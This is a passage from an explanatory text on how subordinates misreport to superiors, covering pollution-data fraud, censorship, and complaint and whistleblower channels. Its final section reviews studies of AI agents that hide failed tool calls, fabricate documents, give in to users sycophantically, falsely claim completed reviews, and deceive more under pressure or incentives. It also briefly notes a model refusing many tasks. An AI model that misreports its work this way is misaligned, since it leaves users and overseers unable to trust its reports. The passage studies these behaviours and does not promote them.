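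Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked for jumps in reported pollution at 654 stations in 123 cities, which had joined the network on different dates. Reported PM10 rose immediately after joining by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the change. Neither the haze measured by satellites nor the weather changed abruptly. Unlike Ghanem and Zhang's test, this method can detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading.

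Cities could join before their official deadline, so some might have hidden their earlier false reports by joining when the air usually improves. But among the 84 cities that joined on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. The researchers also found that the stricter rule on hours could not produce the jump by itself.

In 33 of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, the rise was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption did not reliably predict whether it had understated its pollution. Incentives explain the pattern better, because PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials gained little by changing other figures. When the network took over, nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide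 readings did not clearly change.

The Chinese study is stronger evidence that automation improves the accuracy of reports than that it reduces pollution. Pollution fell later, but automation was one part of a national campaign against pollution, and the study did not separate the effect of automation from that of the other measures. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled when the automatic readings began, probably because people learned more about pollution from the new figures or from the publicity around them.

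### How people get round a check

Automation protects a reading after the sensor has taken it, but people can still tamper with the sensor. Officials in Xi'an stuffed yarn into air-quality detectors after the new network had reached China's large cities, and Chinese media have reported people spraying water near monitors. The network raises an alert when readings from nearby stations differ. This helps detect tampering at one station, but an official who tampers with every station in his city may not trigger it. A satellite could still detect the difference between the reported and actual pollution, because he can't tamper with the satellite.

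In Gujarat, auditors and factories arranged visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters for three days a year and switch them off afterwards. Some of the 29% of readings that looked false may therefore have been accurate on the day they were taken. Advance notice can't easily explain the difference between the two systems, because factories had it under both.

The same three visits are much more useful if they are unannounced. If a factory switches off its filters on half of all days, three visits on random dates have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. If it switches them off on one day in ten, the chance is only 27%, so occasional cheating is still hard to detect.

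People may also neglect whatever the inspector does not measure. If the director checks only foundations, her managers may repair them with money meant for the pumps, and every report about the foundations will be true. She could reduce this by choosing at random which part of a station to inspect and not telling anyone beforehand. Such inspections would not have stopped the Indonesian officials from hiring their relatives. The main measure of missing money did not count this hiring if the relatives did the work and were paid normal wages.

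### Whether the effects last

The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors might eventually collude with the colleges that checked them. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from an organisation that promotes this kind of research, credits the study with clear recommendations, which the researchers took to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Regulators' interest does not establish that Gujarat's auditors stayed honest. The Indonesian experiment followed only one road project in each village, so it does not show how officials would respond to an audit every year. They might learn to hide theft by keeping perfect receipts for gravel that was never delivered.

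The evidence from China is better. Greenstone and colleagues found that reported pollution stayed higher for the 12 months they tracked after automation, and the version they published in 2022 calls the increase lasting. According to VoxChina's *China's War on Pollution*, the automatic monitors recorded a fall of about 40% in fine-particle pollution in the five years after 2013, and satellite data show similar declines. Widespread tampering would probably have made the monitors show a much larger fall than the satellites, but agreement on the national trend can't rule out tampering in individual cities.

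### When the superior does not act on the findings

Accurate reports deter nobody if the superior ignores them, because detection then carries no penalty. In Gujarat, more honest audits barely increased the share of pollution readings within the legal limit. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, apparently because those slightly over the limit had little reason to fear punishment. The regulator's records show that when its inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

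Under the old system, the regulator had largely stopped using the audits because it assumed they were false. Auditors then had little reason to make them accurate, since nobody was likely to act on them. Factory owners even sued to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but they lost and kept paying for the audits.

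## Channels that bypass the chain of command

A *bypass channel* carries information to the top without passing through the officials it concerns. A surveyor can check a report only if somebody sends him to the right site, and people outside the management chain often know which site that is before the director does. For example, householders see that the water is brown, and a labourer knows that the district manager's cousin supplies the gravel.

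If the district manager ignores the warning about moving ground, the engineer could write to the director privately or talk to a newspaper. The private letter suits the director better, but the district manager may have a friend who opens her post. He can't intercept a newspaper story, but the company's shareholders will read it too, and some may decide to replace the director.

### Why some dictators allow a freer press

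A dictator faces the same choice with more at stake. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models a ruler whose income depends on his officials working well, but who can't see how well they work. A free press reports their failures, so he can punish those responsible, and the others take more care. But citizens also learn from the press how badly he governs, and that others know it too, which makes it easier for them to revolt together.

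The following numbers are illustrative. Taxes bring the ruler 10 if the press is free and 6 if he censors it, because officials neglect their work under censorship. He stays in power with probability 0.7 under a free press and 0.9 under censorship, and gets nothing if he loses power. His oil revenue is the same however badly officials work.

| Oil income | Expected income with a free press | Expected income with censorship |
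|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 23.4 |

A ruler does better with a free press if he has no oil, and with censorship if his oil brings in more than 8. A free press would still add 4 to the oil-rich ruler's tax revenue, but he has more to lose if it helps to overthrow him.

The ruler could instead use a secret service to watch his officials without the public learning anything. According to *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, the secret service may collude with the officials, and preventing this is expensive. Tirole found the same problem with a supervisor and a worker. Egorov and Sonin add that a ruler who depends on his secret services in effect shares power and money with them.

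To test the theory, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin compared countries' press freedom with their oil wealth over several years. The link between oil and a less free press in dictatorships held even when they compared each country only with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries in culture or religion can't explain it. But the link could also have other explanations. Oil money pays for censors and police too, so a ruler might restrict the press simply because he can now afford to.

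Some rulers try to get information without risking revolt. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that Chinese censors left criticism of the government online but blocked information that would help people act together. In a model by Mehdi Shadmehr and Dan Bernhardt, the state lets moderately bad news through because citizens who heard nothing might suspect something far worse.

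### Sen's claim about famine

The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He gave two reasons. Newspapers tell the government about hunger that local officials in remote districts may be hiding. Elections and opposition parties then give the government a political reason to act.

Sen mainly compared India and China. Some two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, but India had no famine on that scale after independence in 1947. China had a far worse one in 1959–61. Sen did not claim that a free press prevents hunger in general. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to kill more people every eight years than the Chinese famine had. Newspapers are better at reporting sudden disasters than chronic hunger.

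Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested Sen's reasoning in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002). They used records from 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992 to measure how much state governments increased food distribution when harvests fell, and disaster relief when floods damaged crops. A 10% fall in food production went with a 1% rise in public food distribution in a state with median newspaper circulation, and a rise of about 2.3% in a state at the 75th percentile. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the difference, as we would expect if they cover local crop failures more closely than the English-language press. Governments also responded more where turnout was higher and elections were closer.

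States where people buy many newspapers may also have more politically active citizens, so some of the effect may not come from the newspapers. All 16 states held elections, so the study does not show what a free press would achieve without elections. It also measures food and relief spending rather than deaths.

Critics of Sen's broader claim point out that, for much of the twentieth century, few countries were both democratic and poor enough to be at risk of famine. The claim also depends on what counts as "substantial". In 2002, Malawi had an elected government and private newspapers, yet hundreds or perhaps thousands of people died of hunger. Official estimates had exaggerated the harvest of cassava and other root crops, which helped hide the shortage. Some governments have also prevented famine without free elections. Kenya was a one-party state when it imported enough food to get through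 the drought of 1984, and China has had no famine since the early 1960s.

### What one-party states use instead

Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) that communist parties could reduce the dictator's dilemma because they built confidential channels from the population to the leadership. Their secret police reported on public discontent, and state journalists wrote some articles only for senior officials. In China, the state news agency Xinhua still produces such internal reports, in which journalists can describe what they could never publish.

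Confidentiality doesn't protect the journalist from the officials he reports on. Yang Jisheng, a Xinhua journalist who wrote a history of the Great Leap famine, interviewed a colleague who had been the agency's correspondent in Xinyang, one of the worst-affected places. In late 1959 the man looked out of a bus window and saw one corpse after another in the ditches. He wrote nothing about it because he had seen what happened to people who told the truth.

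Secret police reports can also be accurate and have no effect. In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, reported much of the population's discontent to the party leadership. Erich Honecker, who led the country until October 1989, said after his fall that he had paid little attention to these reports because he could find the same information in the Western media.

Complaints are voluntary, unlike the information the secret police collect. Dimitrov treats them as a measure of trust, because people write to the authorities only if they expect an answer. He argues that complaints in Bulgaria fell in the late 1980s because people had given up on the government. A party secretary would therefore have been wrong to take the decline as a sign of contentment.

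Long before the Communist Party used confidential reports, China's Qing emperors let senior local officials send them memorials in confidence. Miao, Noe and Yan (2024), in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, study the memorials about natural disasters. They treat reporting as a strategic decision, because an official who exposed another risked retaliation and might have gained more by colluding with him.

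Beijing also sends inspection teams to the provinces. Their members don't owe their jobs to the local party secretary. Because they don't know the area, they announce a telephone number and a postal address when they arrive, so that residents can tell them where to look.

Local newspapers can expose officials too, but the same officials often control them. Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found that Chinese local newspapers underreported corruption scandals involving senior officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in those scandals. They left out more when the official was well connected, and less when the newspaper depended on advertising revenue, which gives a newspaper a reason to print what its readers want.

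Journalists have more freedom to report on officials at the bottom of the hierarchy. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, describes an investigation of township leaders by the newspaper *Southern Weekly*. The investigation drew on the phone records and expense logs of someone called Wang, whom the leaders had pressed to file false expense claims. Official spending at four local restaurants had risen from 70,000 yuan in 2022 to nearly 200,000 in 2023, and the leaders had gambled inside the police station. A township is the lowest of China's five levels of government, so the story threatened no senior officials.

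### The complaints a Chinese prefecture left out

Chinese citizens can complain through government offices, telephone hotlines, websites and apps. In theory this solves the problem of collusion, since a farmer has no reason to protect an official who seized his land, but it still depends on someone reading the complaints and passing them on.

In December 2014, someone leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a prefecture (the level between province and county) in south central China. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) calls it J. Prefecture. The department collected online complaints and described them in regular reports. It sent some of these reports to the province and circulated others only within the prefecture. Pan and Chen could therefore see the complaints that officials thought important enough to record but kept from their superiors, which researchers almost never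 see.

Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 different complaints and sent 590 of them, or 42%, to the province.

| Subject of the complaint | Number recorded | Share sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 50% |
| Anything else | 1,011 | 43% |

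A county counted as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top party leaders had been born or had worked there. Almost identical complaints could get different treatment. The department reported to the province that police in one county had tortured suspects, but did not report that officers in another had beaten citizens outside a conference on social stability.

The department's choices fit its incentives. Its head sends reports to the provincial propaganda department, but it is the prefecture's leaders who decide whether he is promoted. When Pan and Chen controlled for other features of the complaints, those about wrongdoing by the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to be reported upward. Among complaints about county wrongdoing, the gap between counties with and without ties was 11 points, but the evidence for it is weaker (significant only at the 10% level).

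The department does not seem to have picked out the most important complaints to send up, as an honest summary would. Complaints that affected a group of people were 46 points less likely to go up than those that affected one person or household. The complaints with the most positive tone were 51 points more likely to go up than the most negative. Complaints that needed the province's help were not more likely to go up, although only about 1% of complaints did need it.

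The department concealed wrongdoing mainly by leaving it out of its reports rather than by changing what the complaints said, so everything it sent up could be true. Pan and Chen think omission is safer for officials than inventing statistics, because a department that regularly sends up real complaints appears to be doing its job.

Most of the complaints also stayed online. The prefecture could delete posts from its own websites but not from national ones, so provincial officials could have found them, though only with a great deal of work. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that one person would need 2,080 hours, a full working year, to identify three years of strikes from posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Provinces therefore still relied on reports from the level below.

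The emails don't include telephone calls or meetings, so the province may have learned some of the missing information another way. The propaganda department wasn't responsible for checking complaints, and some of those it left out may have been false. The emails also come from a single prefecture, J. Prefecture, but it doesn't appear to be unusual. Pan and Chen thought its leaders had more reason to hide things than provincial leaders had to look for them, because the prefecture's leaders still hoped for a senior party post in the province. Of 54 other prefectures chosen at random, 45 had leaders in the same position.

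### Complaints about polluting factories

A later experiment, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), found that complaints in China can work very well. Large polluting factories there have automatic monitors whose readings are public. The researchers randomly assigned factories to three groups. When a factory in the first group broke the pollution limit, citizen volunteers complained to the regulator publicly on Weibo. For the second group they complained privately, and for the third, a control group, they did nothing.

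Public complaints reduced later violations by about 62%, while private ones had a much smaller effect. The researchers also added "likes" and "shares" to some randomly chosen public complaints, and regulators put more effort into those cases. This suggests that regulators were responding to how many people might be watching.

The researchers varied the share of factories that received complaints in different prefectures, to test whether regulators neglected other factories while dealing with the ones that volunteers complained about. They found no sign that pollution from the other factories cancelled out the improvement. The monitors are a weaker point in the evidence, because they stand on the factories' own premises and managers could have tampered with them instead of cutting pollution.

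Both studies are about public complaints, so publicity alone can't explain why one set had so much more effect than the other. One difference is whom the complaints accused. A complaint about a factory embarrasses the local regulator only if he ignores it, while a complaint that the prefecture's leaders embezzled money embarrasses them as soon as the province reads it. In J. Prefecture, the leaders' own subordinates decided whether the province would read these complaints.

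The factory complaints were also much easier to check. A volunteer could cite a monitor reading that anyone in Beijing could look up, while somebody would have to investigate a villager's claim that an official had sold a reservoir. And the regulator could inspect and fine the factory directly, whereas the propaganda department could only pass a complaint on.

The studies also measured different things. Pan and Chen measured whether complaints reached the province, not whether anyone dealt with the problems. A prefecture might hide a complaint from the province but still stop the abuse. Buntaine and colleagues measured pollution, but not whether more senior officials ever learned of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Chinese citizens can discipline any official by posting on Weibo. A mayor might protect his brother's factory just as he might protect a county where he used to work.

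### Hotlines and rewards in companies

Many companies let employees report misconduct by telephone or online, often through an outside firm. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found a reason for directors to hope that employees use these hotlines, though directors may be tempted to take silence as a good sign. They obtained more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through one large hotline provider.

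A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. If reports mainly reflected the amount of misconduct, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. Employees probably report more where they expect managers to listen, much as nurses recorded more errors in hospital units where they could talk about them openly. The hotline may therefore not explain the whole difference, since companies whose managers listen might have had fewer lawsuits even without one.

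An internal hotline does little for an employee whose complaint is about the people who run the company. He can go to a journalist or the government instead, but doing so may seriously harm his career. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The accusations in these cases became famous, so employees who raise smaller matters may fare better.

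Payment can make up for some of this risk. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf. If the suit succeeds, the person usually receives 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

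*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, examines decisions by American appeals courts that made whistleblower suits more rewarding in some parts of the country. After these decisions, whistleblowers filed more suits. The government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share, and more cases ended in a settlement. Because the government would be expected to drop worthless suits quickly and join fewer of them, this is evidence against the criticism that rewards mostly encourage worthless accusations. Critics also say that rewards lead employees to skip the internal hotline, but the study found no significant effect on internal reporting. Even with larger rewards, whistleblowers still suffered retaliation and had difficulty finding new work.

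The False Claims Act discourages made-up accusations because it pays whistleblowers only when the government recovers money. A flat fee for every accusation would encourage them. But because the reward is a percentage of the recovery, employees may be tempted to wait while a fraud grows. If it grows by $1 million a year and the reward is 20%, an employee who reports it after three years can expect $600,000, compared with $200,000 after one year. The law reduces this temptation by generally letting only the first person to file claim the reward, so anyone who waits may lose it to a colleague.

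False reports are a problem even when nobody pays for them. Suppose managers at 25 of the waterworks company's 625 field offices are stealing. Employees report 20 of these offices, but through spite or misunderstanding they also report 5% of the 600 honest ones, which is 30. This means 60% of the 50 reported offices are honest. The hotline is still useful, because the director can inspect 50 offices instead of 625 and miss only five where managers are stealing. It becomes dangerous if she dismisses managers without inspecting their offices.

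### A route for the engineer's warning

The director wants the engineer to be able to tell her about the moving ground when his district manager won't. She could open a mailbox for such warnings, but if the district or regional managers run it, J. Prefecture's omissions will recur at her company. Whoever reads the letters should depend on her for promotion, not on the managers accused in them.

The engineer must also expect to keep his job if he reports a problem. Removing his name, as NASA does with pilots' reports, will not hide his identity if only four people work at his site, so the director also has to discipline managers who punish honest warnings.

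Even a safe mailbox will stay empty if nobody acts on the letters. If the director repaired two foundations last year because of warnings and told everyone, the engineer has reason to think his own warning is worth sending.

The director then has to check what she receives. Reports of moving ground are well suited to a mailbox because a surveyor can measure the movement within days. In the Soviet Union of the 1930s, people could denounce almost anyone in a letter to the party or the police, and the authorities often acted on the letter without checking it. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick found that some people denounced neighbours whose rooms they wanted.

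None of this helps if the director has ordered the company to ignore the ground, because the mailbox delivers the complaint to her. The engineer would need a regulator, a court or a newspaper that the director does not control, the kind of channel a ruler has most reason to fear.

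## How AI systems misreport to the people they work for

The director of the waterworks company could bypass several levels of managers by having an *AI agent* read all 6,250 pages that her field offices write each month. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file reader or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps and then reports the result. It has no salary or district manager, so it lacks some of the reasons employees have to distort their reports. But the director sees only its final report, and she would have to do much of the work herself to check whether it opened every file.

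### Training from human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of writing. Most developers then train it on people's judgements, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters read two responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to score any response. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Some developers now also use judgements from other AI systems.

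The score can reflect only what the rater noticed. Suppose an agent cannot open a file. The rater gives 0.3 to a report that admits this. She gives a report that claims success 1 if she believes it and 0 if she finds out it is false. If she catches fewer than 70% of false claims, they score higher on average than admitting the failure, so training will make them more common. This can happen without anyone asking for false claims or the model planning to deceive anyone.

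For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. For example, a program can run code and check whether the output is right. But if its tests cover only some of what the code should do, training rewards code that passes those tests, whether or not the rest works.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), found it in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

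To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. They had another model label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response the rater preferred. But no single feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

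Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a small preference of this kind into a large change in behaviour. In their idealised account, the trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(βr),

where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the training. In the usual reward model, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first response to the second.

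This training magnifies the raters' preference, whether they favor agreement or correction. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and a model agrees with it 30% of the time before training. If raters prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time, that response scores 0.2 higher than a correction. The trained model then agrees 54% of the time if β, the strength of training, is 5, and 76% of the time if β is 10. If raters instead prefer the correction 55% of the time, agreement falls to 14% and 5% respectively.

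Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on about 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

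This test supports the mechanism well, because the scores predicted the direction of the change. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain as a measure of everyday use, since the researchers chose questions that contained a false belief and told a model to write the agreeing answers. They only conjecture that raters lean this way because they find agreement more supportive or share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the model will be more sycophantic when the people who write the questions also rate the answers.

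The result resembles the reports of Prendergast's yes man, who works out what his boss thinks and what he will gain by agreeing. But a trained model can give the same agreeable answers without working this out, because training has already made them more likely.

A director who tests a model's answer by questioning it may lead the model to abandon a right answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) had six older models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and then asked them to reconsider. The models changed 4 to 11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34% when the user claimed they were wrong. In the second case, they gave up a right answer on average about three times as often as a wrong one. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 6 points, but changes on that scale should have reduced it by about 13,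 so the exact sizes deserve little weight. The direction of the effect agrees with the earlier study.

### Agents that conceal a failure

Sycophancy concerns what a model tells a user about the world, but an agent also has to tell the user what it did. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a term from research on human organisations to define *agentic upward deception*, which occurs when an agent's final report scores as a success but the record of its actions scores as a failure. In symbols, Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where g is the user's goal, R is the report, τ is the record, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

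The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks that they had made impossible to complete as instructed. In the first type of task, the user asked a question about an attached file, but every tool for reading the file was broken. An honest agent would report that it could not open the file. On average, the models failed to report this in 62.5% of cases, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. An agent that guessed still counted as honest if it disclosed that it was guessing.

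Other tasks led to more elaborate concealment. When the researchers placed a readable file with a similar name next to the unreadable one, GLM-4.5 used it without telling the user in 90% of cases, while Llama 3.1 did so in 2.5%. In another type of task, the user asked the agent to download a document that did not exist and then analyse it. In 45% of cases on average, the agents wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. GPT-5 never did this without disclosing it. But when the document existed and the download tool was missing, GPT-5 left the failed download unreported in 72.5% of cases.

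Some ordinary features of a request made concealment more likely. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no space for "I could not open the file" and encouraged the agent to answer anyway. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three of the models, unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Removing the follow-up task, so that the agent only had to download the document, reduced them by 2.5 to 20 points.

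The researchers also told the same three models not to guess or simulate anything and to report problems promptly. The concealment rate fell by 33 to 48 percentage points, a large drop for one instruction, though the paper's abstract calls the effect limited. The agents still concealed 25 to 50% of the failures. The director could not rely on reports from an agent that concealed even a quarter of its failures after she had told it not to.

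### When the agent has something to gain or lose

Guo and colleagues put no pressure on their agents to hide a failure. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, tested what happens when there is some reason to. They wrote 1,532 tasks set in 28 professional fields, each in two versions with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version contained only routine instructions. The other added one of four conditions:

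- pressure, such as an editor's warning that a missed deadline may mean replacement;
- an incentive, such as a better ranking;
- an opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether an attachment is present;
- a conflict, such as an order to preserve an earlier conclusion that new evidence contradicts.

In the three families of tasks, agents used tools and reported what they found, wrote or tested code, or worked through many steps in which they had to correct earlier work as the facts changed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which agents deceived the user, first in the neutral version and then with one of the four conditions added.

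| Model | Using tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |
| Average of all nine models | 9.8 → 51.3 | 9.7 → 37.3 | 31.3 → 87.0 |

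Every model deceived more in every family of tasks when the researchers added a reason to deceive. A low rate of deception in the neutral version did not reliably predict a low rate in the other. On long tasks, for example, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate in the neutral version and the highest when it had a reason to deceive. With that reason added, the average rate was lowest in coding, perhaps because an agent can run tests on its code, so a false claim is easier to expose. Claude Opus 5, however, deceived more when coding than when using tools.

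In the tool tasks, incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, and pressure had the smallest effect on seven. Most accounts of human subordinates give fear a larger role. But the result depends on how strongly the researchers worded the threats and rewards, so it does not show that rewards generally affect models more than threats do.

More reasons to deceive did not always lead to more deception. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of cases with an incentive alone but in 19.3% when the prompt combined all four conditions, because it openly refused 57% of those tasks. It often gave safety warnings, which suggests that it treated requests with more of these conditions as attempts to manipulate it. It deceived most when a request had one modest incentive, which looks more like ordinary work. The researchers tested only one model and always added the conditions in the same order.

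An earlier simulation by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *LH-Deception*, is closer to a working relationship. One model, the performer, advises a start-up through 14 linked tasks, from estimating the market to planning the launch. Another, the supervisor, reviews each attempt, gives feedback, keeps a running score of how much it trusts the performer, and decides whether the task is complete. Events interrupt the work, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks. A third model, the auditor, reads the whole history afterwards and marks each deceptive exchange.

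The auditor found deception in 21.4% of exchanges when Claude Sonnet 4 was the performer and in 79.3% when an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3 was. The other nine models fell in between. Most of the deception was invented information rather than omission or evasion. In separate tests of two models, deception became more common as the events became more stressful, except that GPT-4o deceived less at the highest stress level, where it tended to remind itself to be honest.

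Some of the deception developed gradually. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the exact source of each claim, and it kept failing to, then assured the supervisor that it had absorbed the requirement. The auditor found 7.1% more cases when it read the full history than when it judged only the step after each event. The supervisor also placed less trust in performers that deceived more, which suggests it noticed some of the deception, though a model might also lose trust simply because it writes worse reports.

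### Whether a false report is a lie, and who decides

A false report may be a mistake, and it can be hard to tell whether it is. The director had the same difficulty telling an engineer who had misread his gauge from one who was afraid to send the reading. Guo and colleagues reply that their agents' records often show that the information was missing. One record contains the line "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave the user a specific dose. This proves that the agent had access to the fact that no dose had been found, though it doesn't prove that the agent deliberately hid it.

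The matched pairs in *DecepEval* are stronger evidence against the explanation that models misreport because they can't follow the task. If that were the cause, a model should misreport about equally often in both versions, since the facts and tools are the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misreporting rose from 1.5% to 47.8%, which is too large a difference to explain this way. A threat or a reward might make a model more careless as well as less honest, but carelessness alone would also sometimes lead it to report a success as a failure.

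Other researchers leave intent out. *MCAIR* (2026) uses almost the same definition as Guo and colleagues but treats a false report of completion only as a mismatch with the record, not as evidence of intentional deception. This is the more cautious reading of most of the experiments. A user who acts on a false report loses as much whether or not it was intentional, but the cause matters for preventing others.

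The evidence also depends on who labels the reports, which in most of these studies is another language model. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5, which was also one of the models they tested. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives good reason to doubt such judges. Advani asked five models to read records of customer-service agents at work and decide whether each agent had completed its task. On his measure, a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1, but no model scored above 0.65, even when given a full description of what the agent should have achieved. The models tended to believe agents that ended with a confident statement of success.

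The judge in *DecepEval* has an easier task because it is given the facts, such as which tool failed, and only has to compare the report with them. Twenty volunteers checked 100 of its verdicts, five to each verdict, and their combined view matched the judge's in 97 cases. That is enough agreement to trust a difference of 46 points but not a rate of 1.5%, because a judge that wrongly flagged one honest agent in fifty would produce a rate of 2% even if every agent were honest. The judge also reads the threat or reward in the prompt, which could make it more likely to flag the agents that received one.

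### Tasks that agents could have completed

The test scenarios may not resemble ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues broke their agents' tools on purpose. Missing files and faulty tools are everyday events, as they point out, but their rates apply only to tasks in which something has gone wrong. If files fail to open in 5% of an agent's tasks and it conceals 60% of those failures, 3% of its reports are false.

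Advani used records from existing customer service tests instead of building a trap for the agents. In these tests, agents change flights, process returns or solve telephone problems for a simulated customer, and a database shows whether they did what they claimed. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 of them, which is 36% of the failures but only 6% of all conversations.

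| Type of service | Failed conversations | False claim of success | Open admission of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% |

In the rest, the closing message was ambiguous. Only in the telecom tasks can the simulated customer check whether the service is working, so a false claim is easy to expose, just as a surveyor can expose one by measuring the ground. Telecom tasks may differ in other ways too, and Advani calls for more tests of this kind before concluding that the check caused the difference.

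A newer study comes close to the director's original question of whether the agent read the files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review a set of documents or code, with working tools and no pressure. Each model could handle the text of all the files at once. Eight of the models ran in the software their developers sell. The researchers leniently counted a file as read if the agent's record contained even one line found only in that file.

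The agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, so more than half of all reports misled the user about how much the agent had read. In about half of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another quarter it did not mention the unopened files. The researchers had planted faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

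The models misled in different ways. In 100 runs, Grok 4.6 made only 8 explicit false claims but did not mention the gap in 54 reports. Claude Opus 5 was never silent about a gap. It disclosed a gap in 25 reports and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. A director who looked only for false statements would think Grok 4.6 was much more honest than Claude Opus 5.

GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user in 56 of its 100 reviews, although it deceived in about 2% of the neutral tasks in *DecepEval*. In *DecepEval*, a judge checks whether the agent misrepresented facts it knew. In the reviews, the agent had to keep track of which files it had opened, so some of its false claims may come from poor tracking of its own work. A low rate of deception in one test therefore doesn't mean that a model's reports are reliable.

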